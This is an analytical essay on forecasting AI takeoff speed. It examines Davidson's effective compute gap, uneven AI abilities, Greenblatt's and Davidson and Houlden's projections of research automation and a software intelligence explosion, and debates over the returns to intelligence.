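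The blog post suggests calling AI generally intelligent once nobody can find anything important that it does worse than people. It acknowledges that this point may be hard to identify, just as nobody can name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. It also says that chimpanzees may beat adult humans in a few specific ways, but that these haven't affected which species controls the world. So its argument about the danger of AI doesn't require AI to be better than people at everything.

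The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop the argument in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, disagrees with part of it. He expects even very capable AI to keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and harm its own aims. AI might learn to avoid situations that expose its weaknesses, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system attempting something very large would probably run into some of those situations. If he is right, AI could become far more powerful than people without ever surpassing them on every dimension.

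The largeness reply therefore works well for comparing AI models released several years apart, because the newer one is usually better at almost everything. This is why an index can track AI progress over time. The reply could also work for comparing people with an AI far more advanced than today's. But it fails for comparing people with current AI, since each is well ahead of the other at something, and it would fail for the weak AI at the start of Davidson's takeoff for the same reason. An AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks might be superhuman at those tasks and hopeless at the rest, so no human IQ describes it.

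The effective compute gap doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because its endpoints are defined by the share of tasks AI can do. Only the estimate from brain size assumes that AI has an equivalent IQ. That estimate is least reliable near the end of takeoff, when AI has to do all cognitive tasks. An AI could be better than people by almost any overall measure and still lack one ability that many jobs require, so the gap is probably wider than a comparison of IQs suggests.

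## How large is the gap, and how long is takeoff, if AI abilities are uneven?

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human work as a landscape slowly flooded by rising water. Each point on the land is a task, its height is how hard the task is for AI, and the water level is how capable AI has become. The water covered arithmetic decades ago, but many other tasks are still dry, including some that almost anyone can do.

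Davidson uses this picture in his *Takeoff speeds report* to explain the effective compute gap. A task's area is its economic weight, and its height is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do it. Takeoff starts when water covers 20% of the land and ends when it covers the highest peak. The gap is the difference between those two water levels, measured in orders of magnitude.

The estimate from brain size assumes that AI passes through human IQ levels in order, so the tasks that need an IQ of 155 are always the last it learns to do. If some of the hardest tasks for AI are ones that anyone can do, the gap depends partly on how hard those tasks are for AI, which we can't measure by comparing people.

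### Why the range of human ability is the wrong measure

The unsigned *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests Moravec's picture. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Davidson thanks for the same suggestion, probably wrote it. The reviewer's main criticism is that the gap is between the useful tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest for AI. The range of human ability at a task is separate and can be much wider or narrower than the gap.

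Go illustrates both errors. The range from beginner to champion is too wide, because it includes a lot of ability that nobody pays for, and much of the difference comes from practice and motivation. It is also too narrow, because AI crossed the whole range while it was still far worse than people at other kinds of work.

The reviewer objects less to IQ, because it is a general measure and practice doesn't improve it much. People with an IQ of about 85 can earn money doing some tasks, and more demanding work needs a higher IQ. The reviewer therefore imagines plotting tasks on a graph. The horizontal axis is the minimum IQ a person needs to do a task, and the vertical axis is how much harder the task is for machines than for people. Automation begins in the bottom left corner and ends in the top right.

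The estimate from brain size covers only the horizontal distance. The reviewer calls it a "potentially extremely loose" lower bound on the gap.

### When the lower bound fails

We can test this claim with numbers. Suppose a task's height is its difficulty for people plus its extra difficulty for machines, both in orders of magnitude. Difficulty for people runs from 0 to 2, as in Davidson's main calculation from IQ, and extra difficulty for machines runs from 0 to 3, an invented range. The gap then depends on which combinations of the two occur.

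| Pattern | Lowest task | Highest task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination occurs | 0 | 5 | 5 OOMs |
| Tasks hard for people are easy for machines, with one exception that is hard for both | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Tasks hard for people are always easy for machines, and the reverse | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the task hardest for people has a height of 2 + 0, and the task easiest for people has a height of 0 + 3. The two kinds of difficulty mostly cancel, leaving a gap of 1 OOM. Human difficulty alone would give a gap of 2 OOMs, so the estimate from brain size is too high here and isn't a lower bound.

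If human difficulty spans *H* OOMs and machine difficulty spans *M*, the general rule is:

|*H* − *M*| ≤ gap ≤ *H* + *M*

The gap can be smaller than the human span *H* only if the machine span *M* is less than twice *H*. If the human span is 2 OOMs and the machine span is 4 or more, the gap would be at least 2 OOMs whatever the pattern of abilities.

These gaps start from the easiest task, whereas Davidson's starts when AI can do 20% of tasks. If tasks are spread evenly across the whole graph, starting at 20% reduces the gap from 5 OOMs to about 3.5. The gap due to human difficulty alone also shrinks, from 2 OOMs to 1.6, so including machine difficulty still roughly doubles the gap.

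Moravec's paradox is some evidence for the pattern that breaks the bound. Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Davidson's definition of cognitive work includes perception, so such tasks matter here.

But the pattern would have to be almost perfect, because takeoff ends only when AI can do everything. A single task that is hard for both people and AI raises the gap from 1 OOM to 3. Directing a long research project seems to be such a task, since few people can do it well and AI has also done it poorly. Tasks that are easy for both, such as correcting spelling, also widen the gap by lowering its starting point. The lower bound therefore probably holds, although logic alone doesn't guarantee it.

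### How Davidson reaches 4 OOMs

Davidson raises his IQ-based estimate from about 1 OOM to 2–3 to allow for uneven ability, but he doesn't calculate the increase. On the reviewer's account, he is assuming that machine difficulty adds only 1 or 2 OOMs, which is small compared with what he finds when he looks at AI itself.

Davidson's most direct evidence compares different tasks. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language benchmarks to estimate how much more training each benchmark would need. With straight-line extrapolation, the first benchmark passed 90% with about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less training than the last. With an S-shaped curve, the difference was about 5 OOMs. Davidson drops a benchmark that closely resembles the models' training, then allows for better ways of using compute, reducing the gap to 3 OOMs. He adds 2 back because researchers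 choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while paid work varies much more in difficulty.

Training methods also differ in how much compute they need. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II partly by reinforcement learning, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The language model GPT-1 was nearly as large, with 117 million parameters, but took only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 4 OOMs less. If some jobs need only a language model and others need training like AlphaStar's, the extra compute could add to the differences among language tasks. The reviewer points out that the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task could then be more than 8 OOMs apart.

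Training AI to do long tasks may take a lot of computation for a similar reason. If AI has to work for a month before anyone can tell whether it has done well, each piece of feedback takes far more computation than feedback after ten seconds of work. A month is about 5 OOMs longer than ten seconds. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he doubts that training for long tasks has to work this way.

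The gap may be smaller if companies find it hard to use AI for only part of a job. Someone has to prepare the AI's inputs, check its work and fit it in with everything else, so AI might become useful only when it can do nearly the whole job. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, with each job using 90 of them, and supposes that AI is no use in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, almost every job becomes partly automatable when AI has learned about 88 of the 100.

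This could make the gap much smaller. If the 100 tasks are evenly spaced over 5 OOMs, going from the 20th to the 100th takes 4 OOMs, but going from the 88th to the 100th takes only 0.6 OOMs. Real companies are more flexible than this, since many already use AI for small parts of a job, but the example shows how takeoff could be short even if tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

These are Davidson's eight considerations, with the weights he gives them:

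| Evidence | Effect on the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | sets a maximum | 5 |
| Differences between domains | about 5 OOMs, at least 3, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | makes it smaller | 4 |
| What the best AI couldn't yet do | limits how early takeoff can start | 3 |
| Progress within one domain | about 5 OOMs, at least 4 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–3 OOMs, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
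| Brain size across species | about 3 OOMs, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Length of tasks | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |

His overall guess is that the gap is about 4 OOMs, with 1 or 8 possible. The guess depends on how much compute full automation requires, for which his median is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If full automation requires only 10³⁰ FLOP, there isn't room for a large gap above the AI of 2022, and he guesses 2–3 OOMs. If it requires 10³⁸ FLOP or more, very long tasks are probably part of the reason, and he guesses 5–6 OOMs.

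### Should lower bounds be averaged?

The reviewer objects to how Davidson combines these figures. Several are lower bounds, and it makes no sense to average those. If one argument shows that a building is at least 10 metres tall and another shows that it is at least 50, the building is at least 50 metres tall, and the first argument doesn't make the average, 30, more likely. The reviewer would therefore use roughly the largest bound.

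Davidson doesn't give a formula for his 4 OOMs, but a weighted average of the five considerations with numerical estimates comes close. The average is 4.2 if we use 2.5 OOMs for brain size and IQ and 5 for the length of tasks. Leaving out the two brain comparisons raises it to 5.0. So the brain evidence lowers the average by about 0.8 OOMs, which it shouldn't do if it only sets a lower bound on the gap.

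Davidson also uses this evidence to argue against large gaps, writing in the Open Philanthropy summary that a gap much higher than 5 OOMs "feels in tension" with how IQ rises with brain size in people and chimpanzees. But the evidence would count against a large gap only if AI's abilities rose together, as people's do. Otherwise it sets only a lower bound, which is consistent with a larger gap.

However, the largest bound tends to be too high, because the estimates contain errors. Suppose the true minimum is 3 OOMs, and four methods each estimate it with a typical error (SD) of 1 OOM. The largest of the four estimates will be about 4 OOMs on average, because it is the one with the most upward error. It is better to leave the brain comparisons out of the average and use them only to check estimates that seem too small.

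The evidence on AI therefore suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. The difficulty of automating part of a job reduces this somewhat, so Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs is still reasonable, but for different reasons.

Scott Alexander also doubts the comparison with people. In an Astral Codex Ten post about Davidson's model, he estimates from brain size and neuron count that less and more able people differ by under 1 OOM of compute. But he says this comparison may be a bad one, because AI could already do things that less able people can't, such as write coherent essays with good spelling and punctuation. If AI can do useful work before it matches even a low-IQ person overall, it can reach 20% of tasks with less compute than the IQ comparison implies. The gap then starts earlier and is wider.

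### From orders of magnitude to years

The same gap can take very different amounts of time to cross. Davidson's slower speed comes from Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, in which spending on the largest training run, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms all double about every 2.5 years. Each grows at a continuous rate of about 28% a year, so together they grow at about 84% a year, or 0.36 OOMs a year.

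Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 is more than three times as fast. In his post on AI trends for Redwood Research, he guesses that training compute will grow 3.5-fold a year, because spending grows 2.6-fold and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute. Better algorithms multiply that growth by another 4.5, for a total of 16-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs.

| Gap | At 0.36 OOMs a year | At 1.2 OOMs a year |
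|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| 1 | 2.8 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 5.6 years | 20 months |
| 4 | 11 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 | 22 years | 6.7 years |

The assumed speed affects the length of takeoff about as much as whether the gap is 2 or 7 OOMs. The brain comparisons lower the average gap by 0.8 OOMs, which shortens takeoff by about two years at the slower speed and eight months at the faster one.

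Neither speed is likely to stay constant. In *Bio Anchors*, spending almost stops growing once a training run costs 1% of America's GDP, and the total speed falls to 0.26 OOMs a year. Greenblatt expects growth in compute to slow by around 2029. He estimated in 2025 that about 15% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity was making AI chips, so developers could double that share fewer than three times before they needed new factories.

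If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would grow about 6-fold (0.8 OOMs) a year instead of 16-fold. A gap of 4 OOMs would then take 5 years to cross instead of 3.3. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

Better algorithms could instead become more valuable as training runs grow. The transformer, the neural network design that most language models use, has a larger advantage over the older LSTM at larger scales. The reviewer calculates that this advantage would be about 150 times as large at 10³⁶ FLOP as at 10²⁴, an extra 2.2 OOMs of effective compute. If future designs also improve with scale, measurements from today's training runs will underestimate the speed of the crossing. This is a large extrapolation from one pair of designs, so it justifies wider uncertainty but not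 a correction to the estimate.

### Why AI's own help shortens takeoff

Davidson's full model gives a shorter takeoff than a constant human-driven speed would, because AI helps to improve AI. The calculations in the Open Philanthropy summary show how much each part of the model contributes:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 4 OOMs at an average of 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| Full model, without AI's help | 12 years |
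| Full model, with AI's help | 5 years |
| Median over many simulations | 3 years |

Takeoff is longer in the second row because the full model includes practical limits on investment that the simple division leaves out. AI's help then shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5. When AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks and matches the human work on each, total output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). Output doubles if AI does half the tasks and quadruples if it does three-quarters.

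Output rises further if AI does more work on its tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit the increase. Under Davidson's best guess about these bottlenecks, even unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would multiply output by at most 8.

The smaller of these effects is enough to explain most of the acceleration. Suppose that the share of tasks AI can do rises steadily from 20% to 100% as it crosses the gap, and that the speed of progress is always 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) times what people alone would achieve. Averaging the time each part of the crossing takes gives:

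time with AI's help = time without it × (0.8 ÷ 2) = 0.4 × time without it

This shortens 12 years to 4.8, close to the full model's 5. The first half of the gap takes 3.6 years and the second half takes 1.2. The calculation ignores diminishing returns to research and delays in building chips, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows why the early part of takeoff takes up most of the time.

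The last row of the table is lower for two other reasons. When Davidson runs many simulations with different assumptions, some have low compute requirements for full automation, which rule out large gaps. This reduces the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about 4 years. He also allows for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. AI might already do most research tasks when it does 20% of tasks in the whole economy, which shortens the median takeoff to about 3 years.

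Takeoff takes less than 10 months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth. The slides for a talk on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give half a year for a gap of 1 OOM crossed at 2 OOMs a year, and 16 years for a gap of 8 OOMs crossed at 0.5 OOMs a year. The small gap is paired with a high speed partly because developers can cross a small gap mainly by devoting more of the world's existing chips to one training run.

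Uneven ability can therefore shorten takeoff as well as lengthen it. It widens the gap, but if AI research is low on the landscape, AI starts helping early and crosses the gap faster. The reviewer gives several reasons to think it is low. AI research involves a lot of programming, and a computer can often check whether code works. Benchmarks make progress easy to measure, and little of the work is physical. But AI research also needs deep understanding and creativity, which may be among the last things AI masters.

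AI might also help less than the model assumes. Alexander tried different settings in the online version and found two that removed the sudden acceleration. In one, adding more researchers hardly speeds up research, because they get in each other's way or have to wait for earlier steps. In the other, the few tasks that AI can't do hold up everything else. He thinks neither setting matches what economists have observed, though they have no data on an economy with 100 million AI researchers.

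The reviewer also argues that very rapid acceleration is possible only if each improvement in AI quickly helps to produce the next one. If a research laboratory always takes six months to reorganise its work around a new system, progress can't double every month. Davidson treats the difficulty of partial automation as a reason for a smaller gap, which makes takeoff shorter. The reviewer replies that a persistent delay would change the course of takeoff considerably, and that the model should include that delay directly.

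### Why a smaller gap can delay full automation

A smaller gap shortens takeoff, but in Davidson's model it also delays full automation if the compute needed for full automation stays the same. This seems backwards at first, and the reviewer advises Davidson to explain it wherever it comes up.

Suppose full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, so it speeds up research over the last 4 OOMs. With a gap of 1 OOM, AI can't do 20% of tasks until 10³⁵ FLOP, and people have to do nearly all the research until then.

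We can roughly date this with the simplified calculation above. Suppose training runs have reached 10³⁰, people alone add 0.5 OOMs a year, and AI starts to help at 20%, cutting the time for the rest to 0.4 of what it would have been.

| | Time until AI can do 20% | Takeoff | Time until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at 10³², 100% at 10³⁶ | 4 years | 3.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 20% at 10³⁵, 100% at 10³⁶ | 10 years | 0.8 years | 10.8 years |
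| 20% at 10³², 100% at 10³³ | 4 years | 0.8 years | 4.8 years |

The smaller gap in the second row shortens takeoff from about three years to ten months, but full automation arrives 3.6 years later than in the first row. Investment would also grow later, because Davidson assumes that investors start spending much more once AI can do about 6% of tasks.

In the third row the gap is also 1 OOM, but this time because the hardest tasks turn out to be easier than expected, so full automation comes sooner. How a small gap should change the forecast date of full automation therefore depends on which end of the gap has moved.

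The link also holds only if everything else stays the same. Suppose the gap is wide because companies can't easily fit AI into their work. AI laboratories might have the same trouble. AI would then speed up research less, and full automation might come later despite the wide gap.

### What uneven progress up to 2026 implies

By 2026, AI had a long enough record to test the estimate from brain size. GPT-4's exam results in 2023 imply that, on a single scale of intelligence, it was at least as capable as an average person. With a causal correlation of 0.2, going from there to an IQ of 155 takes 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs, or 9 to 18 months at Greenblatt's speed. AI should therefore have been able to do practically all cognitive work by about the end of 2024.

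Experts still seemed to be ahead of AI on abstract puzzles as late as August 2026. The estimate from brain size is therefore wrong as a prediction of the whole gap, but we would expect this if it were only a lower bound.

The same record gives a rough idea of the vertical distance in the reviewer's graph. AI passed the average person on some written exams by 2023, and probably on the puzzles by August 2026. If effective compute grew at 1.2 OOMs a year over that period, the two kinds of test are about 4 OOMs apart. The distance could be smaller, because AI may have passed the average person on the puzzles well before August 2026. But it could easily be larger for other tasks, since AI may still be unable to do some things that ordinary people do every day. A machine span of about 4 OOMs would be just enough to make the lower bound safe for a human span of 2 OOMs.

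It is less clear whether takeoff in Davidson's sense had begun by then. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If effective compute grew by 1.2 OOMs a year, which is a guess, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁹ by autumn 2026. That is above the 10²⁸ that Davidson thought AI would probably need for 20% of tasks, but more than 2 OOMs below the 10³² in his main scenario.

AI's effective compute may itself differ between kinds of work. Greenblatt says that recent improvements in algorithms have been much larger for mathematics and contest programming than for other work, and don't seem to transfer well. His estimate of a 4.5-fold yearly improvement is therefore an average that depends heavily on which tasks he includes. Suppose algorithms improve 10-fold a year for programming and 3-fold for everything else. After four years, AI would have about 2 OOMs more effective compute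 in programming than elsewhere, even if it had started with the same amount in both.

If AI abilities are uneven, the gap depends on what developers choose to work on as well as how hard the tasks are. A commenter on Greenblatt's post expects developers to concentrate on software engineering and AI research, where work is valuable and feedback is quick. AI could then match the best human researchers while its other abilities were only slightly better than before. Full automation of the economy would still be several orders of magnitude away, but AI would already be doing the research needed to get there.

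## What would the correlation imply once AI passes the best humans?

If AI takes over AI research before most other work, it will keep improving after it matches the best human researchers. The ability slope then determines how far it gets beyond them. Using a slope based mainly on exams and contests, Greenblatt projects that AI will be about 6 SDs above the best humans a year after it automates research. A slope based on brain size would put it about 17 SDs above them. Nobody that able has ever lived, so we can't check either figure against people. It would be more useful to estimate how much extra research such an AI would produce.

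### The first year after AI automates research

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt starts from the point when AI fully automates research inside an AI company, meaning that the company could take all but five or ten people off the research and progress would slow by less than 5%. His median guess is that if the company then goes as fast as it can, a year of software improvements would add 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is about five years of progress at the recent pace.

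A company can use better software to run more copies of its AI, run them faster or make them more capable. Greenblatt picks one plausible mix, in which each OOM triples the number of copies, makes each copy 1.25 times as fast and adds 1.2 SDs of ability.

| | When AI automates research | After 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50× | 200× |
| Equivalent number of people | 1 million | 4 billion |
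| Ability, compared with the best human | 0.5 to 1 SDs below | about 6 SDs above |

The starting speed of 50 comes mostly from thinking five times as fast and working three times as many hours, plus two doublings from better coordination and from giving easy steps to a cheaper model. The ability figure is 6 × 1.2, or 7.2 SDs, minus the gap AI still has to close at the start.

In a field of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. If an AI were another 6 SDs better, its lead over the best person would be larger than that person's lead over the median professional. Greenblatt thinks such systems would have about a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year, with advances on the scale of machines that build things atom by atom.

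He also has a way to estimate the gain without exam scores. Suppose AI takes two years to go from matching the median employee of an AI company to matching its best few, a gap of perhaps 3 SDs. Five more years at that rate would add 7.5 SDs. But AI would already be speeding up research while it crossed the gap. If it crossed in one year because progress was three times as fast as usual, the gap would represent three years of ordinary progress, and five more ordinary years would add only 5 SDs. Nobody can use this method properly until AI has crossed the gap.

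### The same year with a slope from brains

A causal correlation of 0.2 between brain size and intelligence suggests a slope of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM. The table below repeats Greenblatt's calculation with several slopes, starting 1 SD below the best human.

| Slope | SDs gained from 6 OOMs | SDs above the best human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per OOM (AI contests) | 6 | 5 |
| 1.2 (Greenblatt) | 7.2 | about 6 |
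| 2 (brains, compute ∝ size²) | 12 | 11 |
| 3 (middle of the brain range) | 18 | 17 |
| 4 (brains, compute ∝ size) | 24 | 23 |

At 3 SDs per OOM, AI would be 6 SDs above the best humans after 2.3 OOMs, which takes less than five months at a steady pace. The steeper slope would matter even if research automation brought far less software progress than Greenblatt expects.

However, 18 SDs is 270 IQ points. If the correlation of 0.2 is causal, a tenfold increase in brain size adds 61 points, so a person would need a brain about 27,000 times the average size to gain 270. The human data cover only a 1.6-fold range of brain sizes. Applying the slope of 1.2 also means extrapolating far beyond the evidence for it, but that evidence comes from AI systems.

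Greenblatt's figure also has a units problem. He takes SDs mostly from broad groups, such as people who sit the SAT, and applies them within a single profession. If researchers' IQs have an SD of 10 points instead of 15, a gain of 7.2 population SDs is 10.8 SDs among researchers. He thinks this matters little compared with the other errors, but in this example it increases the gain in SDs by half.

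### Rank or standard deviations?

Greenblatt's post also gives this projection in terms of rank. Each order of magnitude improves AI's rank 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th best programmer in the world to the 50th best. Once AI passes the best human, the scale continues by imagining more Earths, so AI that ranks ten times better than the best human would be the best out of ten Earths.

The scales diverge because each SD is a larger step in rank than the one before.

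| SDs above the median | Rank in a field of 2 million | Improvement in rank from one SD lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 1 | 300,000 | 3× |
| 2 | 50,000 | 7× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17× |
| 4 | 63 | 43× |
| 5 | best of 2 Earths | 110× |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths | 290× |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths | 770× |

For someone about 1.5 SDs above the median, a 20-fold improvement in rank equals 1.2 SDs, so the rank and SD scales give the same result. For an AI that has just matched the best human, the same improvement equals only about 0.55 SDs. If *E* is effective compute in OOMs and *a* is a constant, the share of people who are better than the AI falls as 10^(−*aE*) on the rank scale but roughly as 10^(−(*aE*)²) on the SD scale.

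After 6 OOMs, AI on the rank scale would match the best person from 1 to 10 million Earths. That is 2 to 2.5 SDs above the best human, compared with 6 SDs above on the SD scale. An AI 11 SDs above the median would match the best person from about 3 × 10²¹ Earths.

Greenblatt prefers the SD scale beyond the human range because of Go. He guesses that the best Go program trainable with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point where programs first beat the best human, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. On the rank scale, at 20-fold per OOM, a program 3 OOMs beyond that point would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths. He expects the rank scale to do better near the top of the human range, since AI has crossed that range more slowly than the SD scale implies.

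Neither scale has a clear meaning far above the human range, where there is no population to define an SD. Greenblatt expects human variation to run out around 7 to 9 SDs above the median. To describe AI at 11 SDs, he has to assume that some underlying quantity produces human differences, follows a bell curve and keeps rising with compute. Psychologists scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the scores can't show that the underlying quantity follows one. In Go, we can avoid the problem by comparing how often programs beat each other. Similarly, a forecaster could compare how much progress AI researchers make with the same chips and time.

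### How much is research taste worth?

To Greenblatt, the best scientist at an AI company seems much better than the median one at getting discoveries out of a given amount of compute, so he doesn't expect the returns to ability to fall as soon as AI passes the best human. But AI 6 SDs above the best human would be far outside this evidence, and he accepts that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range.

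The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model in 2025 that represents this kind of ability as research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, then exceeds it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this superhuman taste lets the model describe takeoff as well as the date when AI automates research.

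In this model, takeoff can speed up without extra compute if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The model treats taste as a single scale that continues past the human range. The best researchers' taste is worth about 3.7 times the median researcher's, and one reader of the model assumes that this gap is 3 SDs. On that assumption, each SD multiplies the value of research by about 1.55, and an AI 9 SDs above the median would have ideas 50 times as good as the median researcher's, though the reader had no idea whether that was right.

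A multiple of 1.55 per SD is reasonable within the human range. It is higher than the 1.34 that a correlation of 0.3 between ability and output would give, but far below the 4.3 we would get if each SD made someone 20% better at every one of Shockley's steps. Beyond the human range, the choice of multiple matters a lot because it compounds with each SD. At 1.55 per SD, AI that is 6 SDs above the best human would have taste worth about 14 times the best human's. At 17 SDs above, it would be worth about 1,700 times as much.

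The first stage of the model also relies on a single scale, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. METR has criticised how sensitive the model is to this measure. Changing one assumption, about whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, can move the forecast date for AI automating coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

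### Will progress speed up or slow down?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) leave out taste and ask how much software improves when researchers do more work. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant and let AI improve only its own software.

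Their main parameter is *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software also means more AI researchers, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. For example, if *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good, which is equivalent to having four times as many researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much effort, so they do it in half the time. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same time as the last. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers.

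More researchers working at once also get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden represent this with a second parameter, *p*, for which their median is 0.3:

time for the next doubling of software = time for the last × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

With their median *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. With their lowest *r*, 0.4, each doubling takes 37% more time, and with their highest, 3.6, it takes 14% less.

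They also assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. In the median case, *r* drops below 1 after about seven doublings, or two orders of magnitude, and progress begins to slow. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years of progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

Their median for *r* comes from a chain of adjustments to data on image recognition:

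| Adjustment | *r* |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gained each time the number of researchers doubled | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more able AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI automates research | 1.2 |

The second row accounts for ability. Davidson and Houlden represent ability as an "abstract scalar" and have to decide how many extra researchers would be as useful as an increase in it. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is as useful as 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They use 2. With the other rows unchanged, using only the experiments would give an *r* of about 1.0, and using only the human studies would give 1.5.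 Whether progress is predicted to accelerate clearly or hardly at all can therefore depend on the evidence about how much ability raises people's productivity.

If extra ability added nothing beyond the gain in efficiency, *r* would be 0.6 or less. Davidson and Houlden make a separate estimate of 1 to 2 from the cost of running AI alone, but it leaves out the last three adjustments.

They describe the result using Greenblatt's rank scale, treating the median technical employee of a leading AI company as the 1,000th best in the world. Going from there to the best is a 1,000-fold improvement in rank. Six orders of magnitude of effective compute improve rank about 10⁸-fold, which they count as nearly three such steps. This assumes that every tenfold improvement in rank is an equal gain in ability. If ability instead follows a bell curve across 2 million people, the whole improvement is less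 than two steps.

### Would experiments hold AI back?

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, and a million AIs doing research at one company would have to share the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments limit progress, more copies of AI, or faster ones, would help much less.

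Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving labour and compute equal importance. Ten times as much labour with the same compute counts as only about 3.2 times as much research input. But Cunningham and colleagues argue that a company spends money on each input roughly in proportion to its importance, and cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's importance is a third instead of a half, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and progress slows from the start.

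Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They respond to the worry about long training runs by pointing out that a company can use some of its gains to shorten training. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, the results hardly changed.

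Researchers also seem to think they could manage with less compute. The *AI 2027* team asked some of them how they would do with a tenth as much, and they expected their progress to slow by 40%. If progress is a power of compute, that implies an exponent of 0.22, well below the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden use. But these are guesses about a situation none of the researchers had been in, and people may underestimate how much they learn from large experiments.

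A better reply is that a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, but a more able researcher has better taste in choosing them. The objection therefore applies more to Greenblatt's 20 million copies than to his 6 SDs of ability. If the objection is right, the projection depends even more on the ability slope.

### Are there diminishing returns to intelligence?

Further gains in ability might matter less and less. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, argued in March 2026 that intelligence is an efficiency with an upper bound, so increasing it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. He accepts that people aren't quite at the bound and that machines have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

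The economist Noah Smith discusses this argument on his blog, Noahpinion, alongside two other arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that some events are too random for anyone to predict much better than trained people already do. They expect, for example, that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better. Clifford Sosin argues that better reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors soon grow into large prediction errors, however well someone reasons.

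These arguments are convincing for elections, but AI research is different because a researcher can often check within hours whether a change made a model better. Sosin himself lists coding and mathematics among the areas where intelligence works well, and Go programs went far beyond the best human without reaching an obvious limit.

The differences among top researchers are also evidence against Chollet's view, if he means that the best people are already near the bound. If they were, someone slightly better than an excellent researcher should produce only slightly more. But among Olympiad contestants, who are all exceptional, a score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the chance of speaking at mathematics' main congress. The doubling partly reflects competition for a fixed number of places, so it overstates how much more the higher scorers discovered.

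A commenter on *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues the opposite from history. The world has far more highly able scientists than it did in 1905, but not proportionally more breakthroughs like Einstein's. The commenter concludes that the easy discoveries are gone and that a breakthrough now takes more intelligence. Another commenter replies that breakthroughs also require a willingness to take unpopular risks, which high-IQ researchers may lack. The historical record is consistent with problems getting harder, but it doesn't show that ability has become less useful for solving them.

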